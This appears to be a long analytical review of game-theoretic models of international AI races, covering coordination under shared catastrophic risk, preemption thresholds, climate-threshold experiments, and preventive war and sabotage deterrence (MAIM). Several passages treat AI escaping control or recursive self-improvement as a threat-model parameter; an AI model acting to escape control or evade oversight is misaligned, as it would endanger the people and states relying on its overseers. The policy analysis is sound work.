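Between the two thresholds, equal rivals face a coordination game. With W at 1 and noise at 0.1, a state facing a C of 2 should pause only if its rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause. The required probability falls to 31 percent when C is 4 and to 13 percent when C is 6. A smaller prize also lowers it, from 79 to 42 percent when W drops to 0.7 and C stays at 2.

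Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar middle range. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium they find. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader holds back to let safety catch up. In between, both racing and holding back are equilibria.

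Firms must trade off growth against survival. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year when they race, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm's capabilities. If the firms slow down to match safety research, their profits grow half as fast. The formula implies that joint restraint pays at least as well as joint racing if capabilities and safety start out level and racing carries a 5 percent annual risk of disaster. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

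In the middle range, each government can learn from a jointly trusted forecast of great danger that its rival would also prefer a mutual pause, but it can't learn what that rival is actually doing. Roussel and colleagues assume that the two governments agree about the danger, using a single value of C for both, and leave the case where their beliefs differ to future work.

Verification gives each state evidence that its rival has paused. It also makes cheating less rewarding, because early detection gives the other side time to respond. When C is 1 in the Roussel model, a state that races alone expects 0.57, against 0.50 from a mutual pause. If inspectors could catch it early enough to cut its chance of winning from 82 percent to 71, racing alone would no longer be better than pausing, even if the rival's response added no danger. Verification can therefore make a pause stable at a level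 of danger where even complete trust in the rival would not be enough.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the same reasoning to agreements that states verify through mechanisms built into computing hardware. It assumes roughly a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if states do not coordinate. In its worked example, a state would rationally cheat only if it thought cheating gave it 3 to 1 odds of winning the race. Slow detection might give a cheater odds that good, so the same forecast could support a pause under one inspection system but not under another.

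### Two other arguments for cooperation

The outlook in Root's RAND model of mutual sabotage improves when the model includes cumulative risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

The main objection is that this argument depends on the size of the risks, which Root describes as "not-yet-quantified". The model gives a reason to think that enough danger would support cooperation, but it cannot show that the real danger is large enough to outweigh the incentives for sabotage, or that both governments would take all of it into account.

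*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers a more precise test in response to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. On this view, a country that held back could not retaliate, so restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

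The essay's reply uses a break-even formula. If a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster needed for a stable pause is 1 / (1 + k). Ash's figure of 50 percent is correct only when k is 1. When k is 99, the break-even chance is 1 percent. According to the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more, which would be enough if k were at least 9.

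The strongest objection is about k. A commenter on the essay points out that the winner might shape the whole future according to its own values, and that a leader might see superintelligence as a way to escape ageing and death. If winning seemed as good as disaster seemed bad, k would be 1 and the break-even chance would return to 50 percent. Two governments could trust the same estimate of the risk and still respond differently because one valued victory more. The essay concedes that verification and assurance are the hard part of an agreement, even when both sides would prefer to keep it.

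### How precise the forecast must be

In the Roussel model, pausing is perfectly safe and racing carries a known risk. Real governments can choose among many speeds and may not know which are too fast. Climate researchers have used laboratory experiments to study how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to play a game in groups of ten. Each player could give up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each chip given earned every member €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before choosing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

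If everyone gives 15 chips, each player spends €6. A player who gives nothing saves €6 but triggers the €15 loss, so nobody gains by cheating. Eight of the ten groups that faced this fixed threshold avoided catastrophe. In each of the other two, one person broke a pledge badly enough to cause the catastrophe. Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which a computerised spinning wheel set between €10 and €20 after they had chosen, and all ten avoided catastrophe.

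Cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain, with the wheel setting it anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. None of the 20 groups in this condition avoided catastrophe, though for half of them the size of the loss was uncertain too. Sixteen gave so little that catastrophe was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80 percent chance of it. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average group gave 77 chips, compared with 151 when the threshold was known. Players proposed higher targets than before but did not meet them, and 82 percent gave less than they had pledged.

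The incentives explain the collapse. Above 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which saves the player who gives it an expected €0.15. With the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20 to that player and €2 to the group, but it costs the player €1. Each player would therefore like the others to pay, and the coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

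These players in effect had a forecast they all trusted. They knew the range of possible thresholds and that a catastrophe would hurt everyone, but the forecast was too vague to make each person's contribution worthwhile.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty about the threshold prevents cooperation. In their theory, full cooperation can be stable only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss from catastrophe divided by the net cost of an expensive chip. With a loss of €15 and a net cost of €0.95, that limit is 15.8 chips. They report results for 500 students, with ten groups in each condition.

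| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that did not reach complete safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so the two papers may share some groups and should not count as separate confirmations.

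Later work suggests that better information can help even when it arrives late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game with 240 people and an expected threshold of $120. Among groups that knew the threshold, 90 percent gave that much, compared with 30 percent of those told only that it lay between $0 and $240. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, 70 percent of groups gave $120. A less precise warning, of between $84 and $156, raised the figure only to 40 percent. With ten groups in each condition, neither improvement was statistically significant.

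Knowing the exact threshold is less effective when restraint requires a large sacrifice. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested 750 people in groups of five. All the groups succeeded when they knew the threshold and could reach it by giving half of their money. When they had to give three-quarters, only 64 percent succeeded. That fell to 28 percent when the threshold was uncertain but still averaged three-quarters.

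### What carries over to loss of control

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI safety has the same weakness as these climate games, because AI developers and governments disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and cannot see how others would respond to it. Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The 2012 experiment supports this claim only for location, since groups did just as well when they did not know how large the loss would be.

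Governments may not need to agree on whether losing control of AI would mean extinction or a disaster that people could survive in order to support restraint, as long as they expect the damage to be very large. A more serious obstacle would be not knowing which capabilities, or what speed of development, would cause the loss of control. An overall probability such as 15 percent does not supply that information. If each increase in speed seems to add only slightly to the danger, each state can reason that its own restraint makes little difference.

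Forecasts about AI may not need to be as precise as those in the laboratory, however, because the dividing line rises in proportion to the potential loss. If each player in the 2014 game had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the line would have been about 105 chips, and cooperation would have been possible in theory even if the threshold could fall anywhere between 100 and 200. States that expected an enormous loss from uncontrolled AI could tolerate much more uncertainty, provided they did not expect to lose as much from restraint.

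In other ways the experiments probably make cooperation look easier than it would be in an AI race. A student who gave nothing saved at most €11 and gained no power over the rest of the group, whereas a state that breaks a pause might win a decisive advantage over its rival. The players also knew the exact odds, while forecasters dispute the chance of losing control of AI. On the other hand, ten strangers choosing once have less opportunity to build trust than two governments that deal with each other for years.

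Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular warning signs. That could reduce uncertainty about what others will do, even if the danger point stayed unknown. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives directly. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. If losing trade costs a country more than it would save by staying out, it does better to join as long as it expects others to join, even if it doesn't know exactly where the danger begins.

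## When a danger shared by all rivals fails to restrain them

In the RAND model and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. By contrast, David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026) that if a catastrophe would strike winner and loser alike, its size has no effect on a state's decision to deploy AGI first. On this view, a forecast of disaster would not slow the race even if all rivals trusted it.

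### How the danger cancels out

Two states compete to deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first is the leader, the other is the follower, and the game ends. Five quantities determine what each can expect:

- V is the value of AGI to the states that benefit from it. It tends to grow over time, with random ups and downs.
- I is what the leader pays to deploy it.
- S is the follower's share of V.
- π is the chance that deployment is safe.
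- D is the cost of a catastrophe to each state.

The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, because a state cannot escape the disaster by letting its rival go first. Tan assumes that a state deploys once leading is worth more than following. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes the catastrophe term, and what remains is positive when V exceeds

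I / ((1 − 2S)π).

This is the preemption threshold, the value at which a state deploys to forestall its rival. The survival threshold is the value at which the leader's own payoff rises above zero, so that deployment is worth its risk:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Suppose that deploying AGI lowers a state's payoff by 1 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that the loser of the race gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, however large the loss from a catastrophe. The survival threshold is 26.25 if that loss is 100, and 251.25 if it is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state deploys when AGI's value is in that range even though it expects a loss. The table shows the payoffs when AGI is worth 10.

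| Cost of catastrophe | Leader expects | Follower expects | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −13 | −20 | 7 |
| 1,000 | −193 | −200 | 7 |

A catastrophe ten times as costly leaves both states far worse off, but the gain from going first is still 7.

The suicide region exists whenever the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold. The inequality printed in the paper for this condition contains V, which appears in neither threshold, so it cannot follow from them. Setting one threshold below the other and multiplying out gives IS < (1 − 2S)(1 − π)D. As long as the follower's share is less than half, the region therefore exists when

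D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) derives the same condition. If the loser gets nothing, the right-hand side is zero and any danger creates a suicide region. If the loser keeps 20 percent, the harm from a catastrophe has to exceed about 1.7 in the example to create one.

As the catastrophe gets worse, the region widens only at the top, by 0.25 for each extra unit of harm in the example. More of the deployments that would have happened anyway become bad bets, but neither state deploys sooner.

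The probability of a catastrophe does not cancel out completely, because a state whose AGI goes wrong never collects the prize. If the chance of safe deployment falls from 80 to 50 percent, the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 2. This deters only weakly compared with the survival threshold, which rises to 102 when a catastrophe is counted as a loss of 100. A forecast of dominance weakens deterrence by raising V and by shrinking the loser's share, which lowers the preemption threshold. Cutting that share from 25 percent to nothing halves the threshold, from 2.5 to 1.25. Tan describes defeat as the end of the loser's sovereignty but gives it a value of zero. Counting it as a loss would lower the threshold further.

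Nuclear deterrence works differently in this framework. A state that refrains from a first strike against a rival able to retaliate can expect peace to continue, so the expected value of waiting is roughly zero. The damage from war then stays in the calculation, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan writes in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that mutually assured destruction is "merely a baseline condition" in the AGI race.

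### Racing in the name of safety

The catastrophe terms cancel only if both states are equally likely to deploy safely. If a state thinks itself safer than its rival, they differ, and the difference favours racing. When the loser gets nothing, such a state deploys once V exceeds

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self,

where π_self and π_rival are its estimates of the chance of safe deployment by itself and by its rival. Tan calls D(π_self − π_rival) the "saviour premium". If a catastrophe costs 100, and a state puts its own chance at 80 percent and its rival's at 79, its threshold is zero. It would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it, simply to keep the rival from deploying one. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is enough. The size of the catastrophe now matters again, but a greater fear of it speeds up the race.

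Both states can hold this belief at once, though at most one can be right. Tan finds the same reasoning among AI companies, citing Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk's founding of xAI as a corrective to rivals such as OpenAI and Google. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly allows that a state might deploy a risky technology early to prevent its rival from cutting corners.

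A trusted forecast that AGI is dangerous in general would not remove the saviour premium, because each government could still think the danger came mainly from the other side. A trusted assessment of each side's safety might remove it for one of them. Suppose both governments accepted that the chance of safe deployment was 80 percent for state A and 79 percent for state B. If a catastrophe counted as a loss of 100, A's threshold would still be zero, but B's would rise to about 2.5, because B would be slightly safer if A deployed first. But it is hard to imagine B's government accepting that it was the more dangerous of the two.

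### What waiting could change

The preemption threshold is based on a comparison between a state's payoff from deploying now and its payoff if the rival deploys now, at the same level of safety. Only the survival threshold accounts for the possibility that neither state deploys yet. The cancellation therefore assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy just as soon and just as unsafely. Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the value of waiting to future research.

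Suppose instead that if a state waits, its rival deploys with probability h, and otherwise neither deploys and both get zero. Deploying now has an expected catastrophe cost of (1 − π)D, while waiting has one of only h(1 − π)D. If the loser gets nothing, the state should then deploy only if V exceeds

(I + (1 − h)(1 − π)D) / π.

The table gives this threshold for the earlier example.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits | Threshold if a catastrophe costs 100 | Threshold if it costs 1,000 |
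|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 50% | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| 0% | 26.25 | 251.25 |

The top row is Tan's preemption threshold and the bottom row is the survival threshold. The catastrophe affects the threshold unless the rival is certain to deploy. If there is a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back, making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the threshold sevenfold. When AGI is worth 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 35 percent likely to wait. If the loss is 1,000, a likelihood of 3.5 percent is enough.

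Inside the suicide region, a state does best to deploy if its rival is about to deploy and to wait if its rival will wait. This is a coordination game, and a worse catastrophe makes it easier for both states to settle on waiting.

Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing. The RAND model describes states before the race, when each can still choose restraint, while Tan's describes them during it, when the rival is already accelerating by default and cannot be deterred from choosing to. But in the RAND model, too, the danger stops affecting a state's choice once its rival is racing. The two models therefore agree on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, but disagree on whether to assume that it is. The start of a race does not make this certain, because two states can both be developing AGI quickly while neither is ready to deploy it, and each might stop if the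 other did.

Waiting may be worthwhile even if the rival is certain to deploy eventually. In Tan's own model, the chance of safe deployment grows with the time τ spent on safety research:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is the rate of learning. If three years of research give an 80 percent chance of safety, a fourth year raises it to 88 percent. Suppose a state expects that, if it holds back, its rival will use the extra year before deploying. It should then deploy at once only if V exceeds about 11.6 when a catastrophe costs 100, or 105 when it costs 1,000, even though waiting means losing the whole prize. This is the saviour premium in reverse, because the rival will be safer later than the state is now.

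*Safety Not Guaranteed* adds this kind of learning to a model of a full race. In each period, two states can deploy the most capable version of a technology that they know how to build, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. A disaster harms both. In one example, enmity is 0.3, so defeat is 30 percent as bad as disaster. If the most capable version carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits in the safest equilibrium. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and both use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. States that distrust each other might end up in a less safe equilibrium, but a shared danger can restrain both sides in this model because deployment becomes safer with time.

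Rivals also sometimes wait in the economic models that Tan builds on. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, find that two firms can both adopt a technology late if the gain from preemption is small enough. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, models two firms competing for a winner-takes-all patent. Sometimes one firm rushes ahead, but in other cases both invest later than a firm without competitors would, because each is afraid of starting a race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one sprints for the finish. Waiting makes sense in that model because the first firm to invest has only begun its research, so its rival can respond and still win. A government that launches a crash programme is in a similar position, whereas the leader in Tan's model wins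 as soon as it deploys.

Tan's argument is strongest near the end of a race. If both states know that one of them will soon deploy, each wants to move just before the other, which pushes deployment earlier until leading is worth no more than following. And if V keeps growing faster than safety improves, it eventually passes the survival threshold, after which deploying becomes the better choice even against a patient rival.

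Tan accepts that verification could help before that point. If inspections show that the rival is technically unable to deploy, a state need not fear preemption and can wait until deployment is worth the risk. Near the end of the race, however, a trailing state could learn from the same inspections that it was about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

### Whether a smaller disaster would deter

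If the cost of catastrophe cancels out of each state's decision, a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster, would help only by leading governments to adopt rules that change the payoffs. Tan gives the examples of a trading agent that sets off a financial collapse and a system that cuts power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid. Some people expect such an event to frighten governments into cooperating, and it might persuade both states that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But that higher estimate would not change their choices, and among states that think themselves safer than their rivals it would speed up the race.

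That prediction depends on the same assumption about the rival. A disaster that both governments watched could make each less certain that the other would deploy, and the table above shows how much a small doubt can matter. The effect would also depend on whose system failed. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and a state initially estimates that its own system and its rival's are each 80 percent safe. If its own system fails and it lowers only its estimate of its own safety, to 78 percent, its threshold rises from 1.25 to about 3.8. If the rival's system fails instead and the state lowers only its estimate of the rival's safety, the threshold falls below zero.

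Tan notes that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of existential risk, and considers this consistent with the model. This is weak evidence for the model, because governments that did not believe the warnings would also have sped up.

### Liability and a shared prize

One of Tan's remedies is a penalty that falls only on the leader, so that it does not cancel. Before deploying AGI, a developer would deposit collateral with an independent custodian, and it would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. With a deposit of K, and nothing for the loser, the preemption threshold becomes

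(I + (1 − π)K) / π.

If a catastrophe costs each state 100, a deposit of 100 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 26.25, where deployment is worth the risk for the leader before counting the penalty. A deposit of 200 raises it to 51.25, where deployment is worth the risk for both states together. From this, Tan derives a general rule that the deposit should be twice what a catastrophe costs each state.

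Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller one would still deter to some extent. The rule also seems to overstate the deposit needed. The formula multiplies the deposit by the chance of a catastrophe, but under the proposal a developer without a certificate loses its deposit whether or not anything goes wrong. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 40 in the example deters as much as 200 does in the formula.

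Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies require an authority able to coerce the competitors, and no such authority exists above states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would match AI developers who could gain by pooling data and computing power. It would charge a fee for each match and spend the money on safety research until the survival threshold fell to the preemption threshold. The matches would also speed up AI development, and Kapelko accepts that the scheme fails if too much of the research it funds also makes AI more capable. The scheme also cannot close the suicide region when the loser gets nothing, because any remaining danger keeps the region open. Even if the loser kept 5 percent of the value, the chance of safe deployment would have to reach about 99.94 percent when a catastrophe means a loss of 100.

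Tan also suggests promising the loser part of the prize, for example through a "windfall clause", an agreement to redistribute AGI profits. The table shows the effect when the harm from a catastrophe is set at 100.

| Loser's share | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 26.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 35 |
| 40% | 6.25 | 43.75 |
| 49% | 51.25 | 51.25 |

The region disappears when the loser's share reaches (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D), which is 20/41 here, or about 49 percent. Most of the effect comes as the share nears that level, so a modest share achieves little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that the winner would not dominate completely, but even a loser that could count on a quarter of the value would have a strong reason to deploy too early. At an equal split, neither state would want to go first, since the follower would get the same share without paying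 for deployment. Tan considers some excess delay acceptable because the losses from it are finite and recoverable, while ruin is not.

Two rival governments would struggle to promise a near-equal split credibly, because the winner would have to hand over the loser's share after gaining enough power to refuse. The more firmly both governments believed that AI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, the less they could rely on the promise. Military supremacy is also harder to divide than profits.

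### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two states that can do research in each period, at a cost. Research sometimes produces useful AI, sometimes causes an accident that harms both states, and may eventually lead to transformative AI, though neither state knows how many discoveries that will take. They study a bargain in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares knowledge in return. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

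The leader is guaranteed to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, because only one of them is testing new systems.

When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. In one numerical example, winning is worth 1 in every later period and losing is worth −4. The states can agree when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of overtaking. At three or more, the leader has too little to fear from the laggard to keep sharing. If losing is worth only −1, they cannot agree at any gap, because the leader does not fear a race enough to share in order to avoid one. A forecast that raises the stakes can therefore make such a deal possible, if ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable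 and transformative AI is probably some way off.

Payments do not always work as a substitute for sharing knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it falls that far behind, so the leader has no reason to start paying. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a broken promise, whereas under a windfall clause the laggard cannot punish a winner that is already dominant. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only payments work, and others in which knowledge-sharing survives even though the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research. Secret research is less tempting when transformative AI is far off or accidents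 would be very harmful.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. These states insisted on that access, and the negotiators added guarantees of it before the UN General Assembly approved the text in 1968. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, but also that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

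The bargain does more to reduce racing than to prevent loss of control. The leader keeps working towards transformative AI, and the model covers accidents from earlier systems but not from transformative AI itself. A laggard that expected the leader to lose control of its AI would have little reason to accept the bargain.

States could also share safety methods. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state that learns how to align AI should tell its rivals, who would probably adopt the solution. They point to the sharing of permissive action links (devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons) with the Soviet Union. If both sides used the same methods, neither would have much reason to think itself safer, and the saviour premium would shrink.

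But a partial improvement in safety can make the race as a whole more dangerous, even though it makes each deployment safer. In the example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, both states can hold back when the risk of disaster is just above 20 percent, but both deploy the most capable version at once when the risk is just below 17 percent. Large enough improvements outweigh this effect.

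## How a forecast of dominance leads to threats and preventive attack

A state that expects its rival to build decisive AI first can race, but it can also threaten the rival's programme, sabotage it, or start a war while it still has a chance of winning. Katzke and Futerman list great power war among the dangers of an American race to superintelligence. The prospect of being attacked might also persuade the leading state to slow down.

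### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, explains why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that each knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is that a government may be unable to bind itself to a bargain, even when both sides agree about who is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A shift in power can create this problem, because a state that is about to become much stronger cannot guarantee that it won't demand more later.

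*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows when such a shift leads to war. Suppose two equally strong states divide something worth 1 in each period. The winner of a war would keep all of it, but the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. If they fight now, each state has an even chance of winning the remaining 0.8, so each can expect 0.4 per period. In the next period, one of them will acquire decisive AI and be certain to win any war. It could then take 0.8 by force, so nobody would believe its promise to accept less. From then on, the other state can expect at most 0.2 per period.

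The rising state can try to prevent an attack by conceding everything in the present period. Let δ (the Greek letter delta) be the value that the declining state places on each next period, as a fraction of the present one. Fighting now is worth

0.4 / (1 − δ)

and waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.2δ / (1 − δ).

Fighting is worth more than waiting when δ is above (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.2), or 75 percent. If δ is 90 percent, fighting is worth 4 and waiting at most 2.8, so the state attacks even though its rival has offered it everything for now. Caring about the future makes war more attractive here, whereas a long future helps to sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game.

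Neither government has to be aggressive or mistaken for this to happen. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to attack later. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk a wider war partly because they feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had a strong incentive to break that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growth caused the war by itself.

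### What a trusted forecast changes

A declining state that doubts the forecast may wait. Suppose it thinks AI might instead leave the balance of power unchanged, in which case it could expect up to 0.6 per period later. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, its expected later share is at most 0.4. That is no less than it would get from war, and it can also have everything in the present period, so it waits however much it values the future. If δ is 90 percent, it attacks once it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will dominate. A trusted forecast that moves it from even odds to near certainty can therefore lead it to attack.

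Better shared information prevents some wars. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon argues that Russia refused to compromise because it underestimated Japan. A forecast that both governments trusted might have led to a settlement.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps hopes that AI could make rivals' forecasts converge. Her essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when states can misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. Fast but visible progress would shorten that period, and AGI could then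 bring forecasts together by simulating crises. This would reduce misjudgement, but it would not help a state that has correctly concluded that it is about to lose its independence.

Powell gives an example in which greater certainty about an adversary's aims made war more likely. In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Hitler while they were unsure how much he wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it could not accept Hitler's demands, and it went to war.

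The speed of an expected shift in power matters as much as its size. In Powell's model, war follows if the shift within one period is larger than what fighting would destroy. In the example, the rising state's expected gain from war increases by 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.8, which is twice the 0.2 that war would destroy. If its chance of victory rose by only 10 percentage points per period, its expected gain would increase by 0.08 each time, and the two states could adjust their bargain at each step. A forecast of a sudden intelligence explosion is therefore more provocative than a forecast of a slow climb to the same dominance.

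A forecast that the rising state will lose control of its AI can also provoke an attack. Suppose the AI has an even chance of escaping control and leaving both states with nothing. The declining state's later share then falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and it attacks if δ is above 67 percent instead of 75 percent, provided that an attack would stop the programme. A government that would pause its own project out of this fear may also want to destroy a rival's. If the rising state trusts the forecast too, it may stop voluntarily, but this removes the reason to attack only if the declining state can see that it has stopped.

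The rising state can avoid war by giving away some of its new power. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, and he interprets this as a way to remove the motive for preventive war. If sharing AI technology raised the declining state's later share from 0.2 to 0.4, that state would have no reason to attack at any value of δ. Stafford and Trager's proposed exchange of knowledge for restraint could work this way, as long as the sharing continued.

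### Deterrence by sabotage

In Fearon's model, a declining state that could commit to fighting later instead of giving in would keep its bargaining power, so it would not need to attack now. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that rivals could use the threat of sabotage in much the same way. It calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics.

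The argument starts from the forecast that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on assurances that it would use this power peacefully. The most likely route to such a lead is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Recursion might also end in loss of control, so rivals would be in danger whether the project succeeded or failed. They would therefore try to disable the project, first through covert interference and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by physically attacking data centres. If the argument is right, belief in dominance restrains the leading state, because a state that expected this response would have little to gain from starting.

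The standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can disable it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes. Both sides must also have a similar idea of when a project becomes dangerous enough to justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think that the first two conditions hold today. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

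These conditions could change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of ballistic missile attack alone and become dangerously unstable. A state that saw its rival hardening a data centre might also act before the work was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and to agree on inspections and a graded series of responses.

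Critics doubt that rivals could agree on when AI progress becomes dangerous. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI progress is gradual. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, also treats a clearly communicated red line as a requirement for deterrence, and concludes that the proposal in its current form does not meet the conditions for stability. He also argues that recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

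Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years to respond, and that vague threats can deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone can see a blackout, whereas a company can automate its research a little more each month without any outsider noticing. Hendrycks and Khoja's stronger argument is that minor sabotage can show a rival what will not be tolerated, though this works only if the victim recognises it as a warning and can tell who sent it.

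Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a related objection, that poor intelligence might lead states to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, with or without their proposal. Any such race would create the underlying fear, but if governments came to regard sabotage as legitimate self-defence, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, they might also resort to it on less evidence.

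The advantage of attacking first could make this worse. Suppose the state that sabotages first has a 70 percent chance of coming out ahead, and its victim has a 30 percent chance. By Fearon's condition for preemptive war, no peaceful division of the stakes is stable unless the two sides' combined losses from conflict would equal at least 40 percent of the stakes. A missile strike on a nuclear power would easily cause losses that large, but a deniable cyberattack might not.

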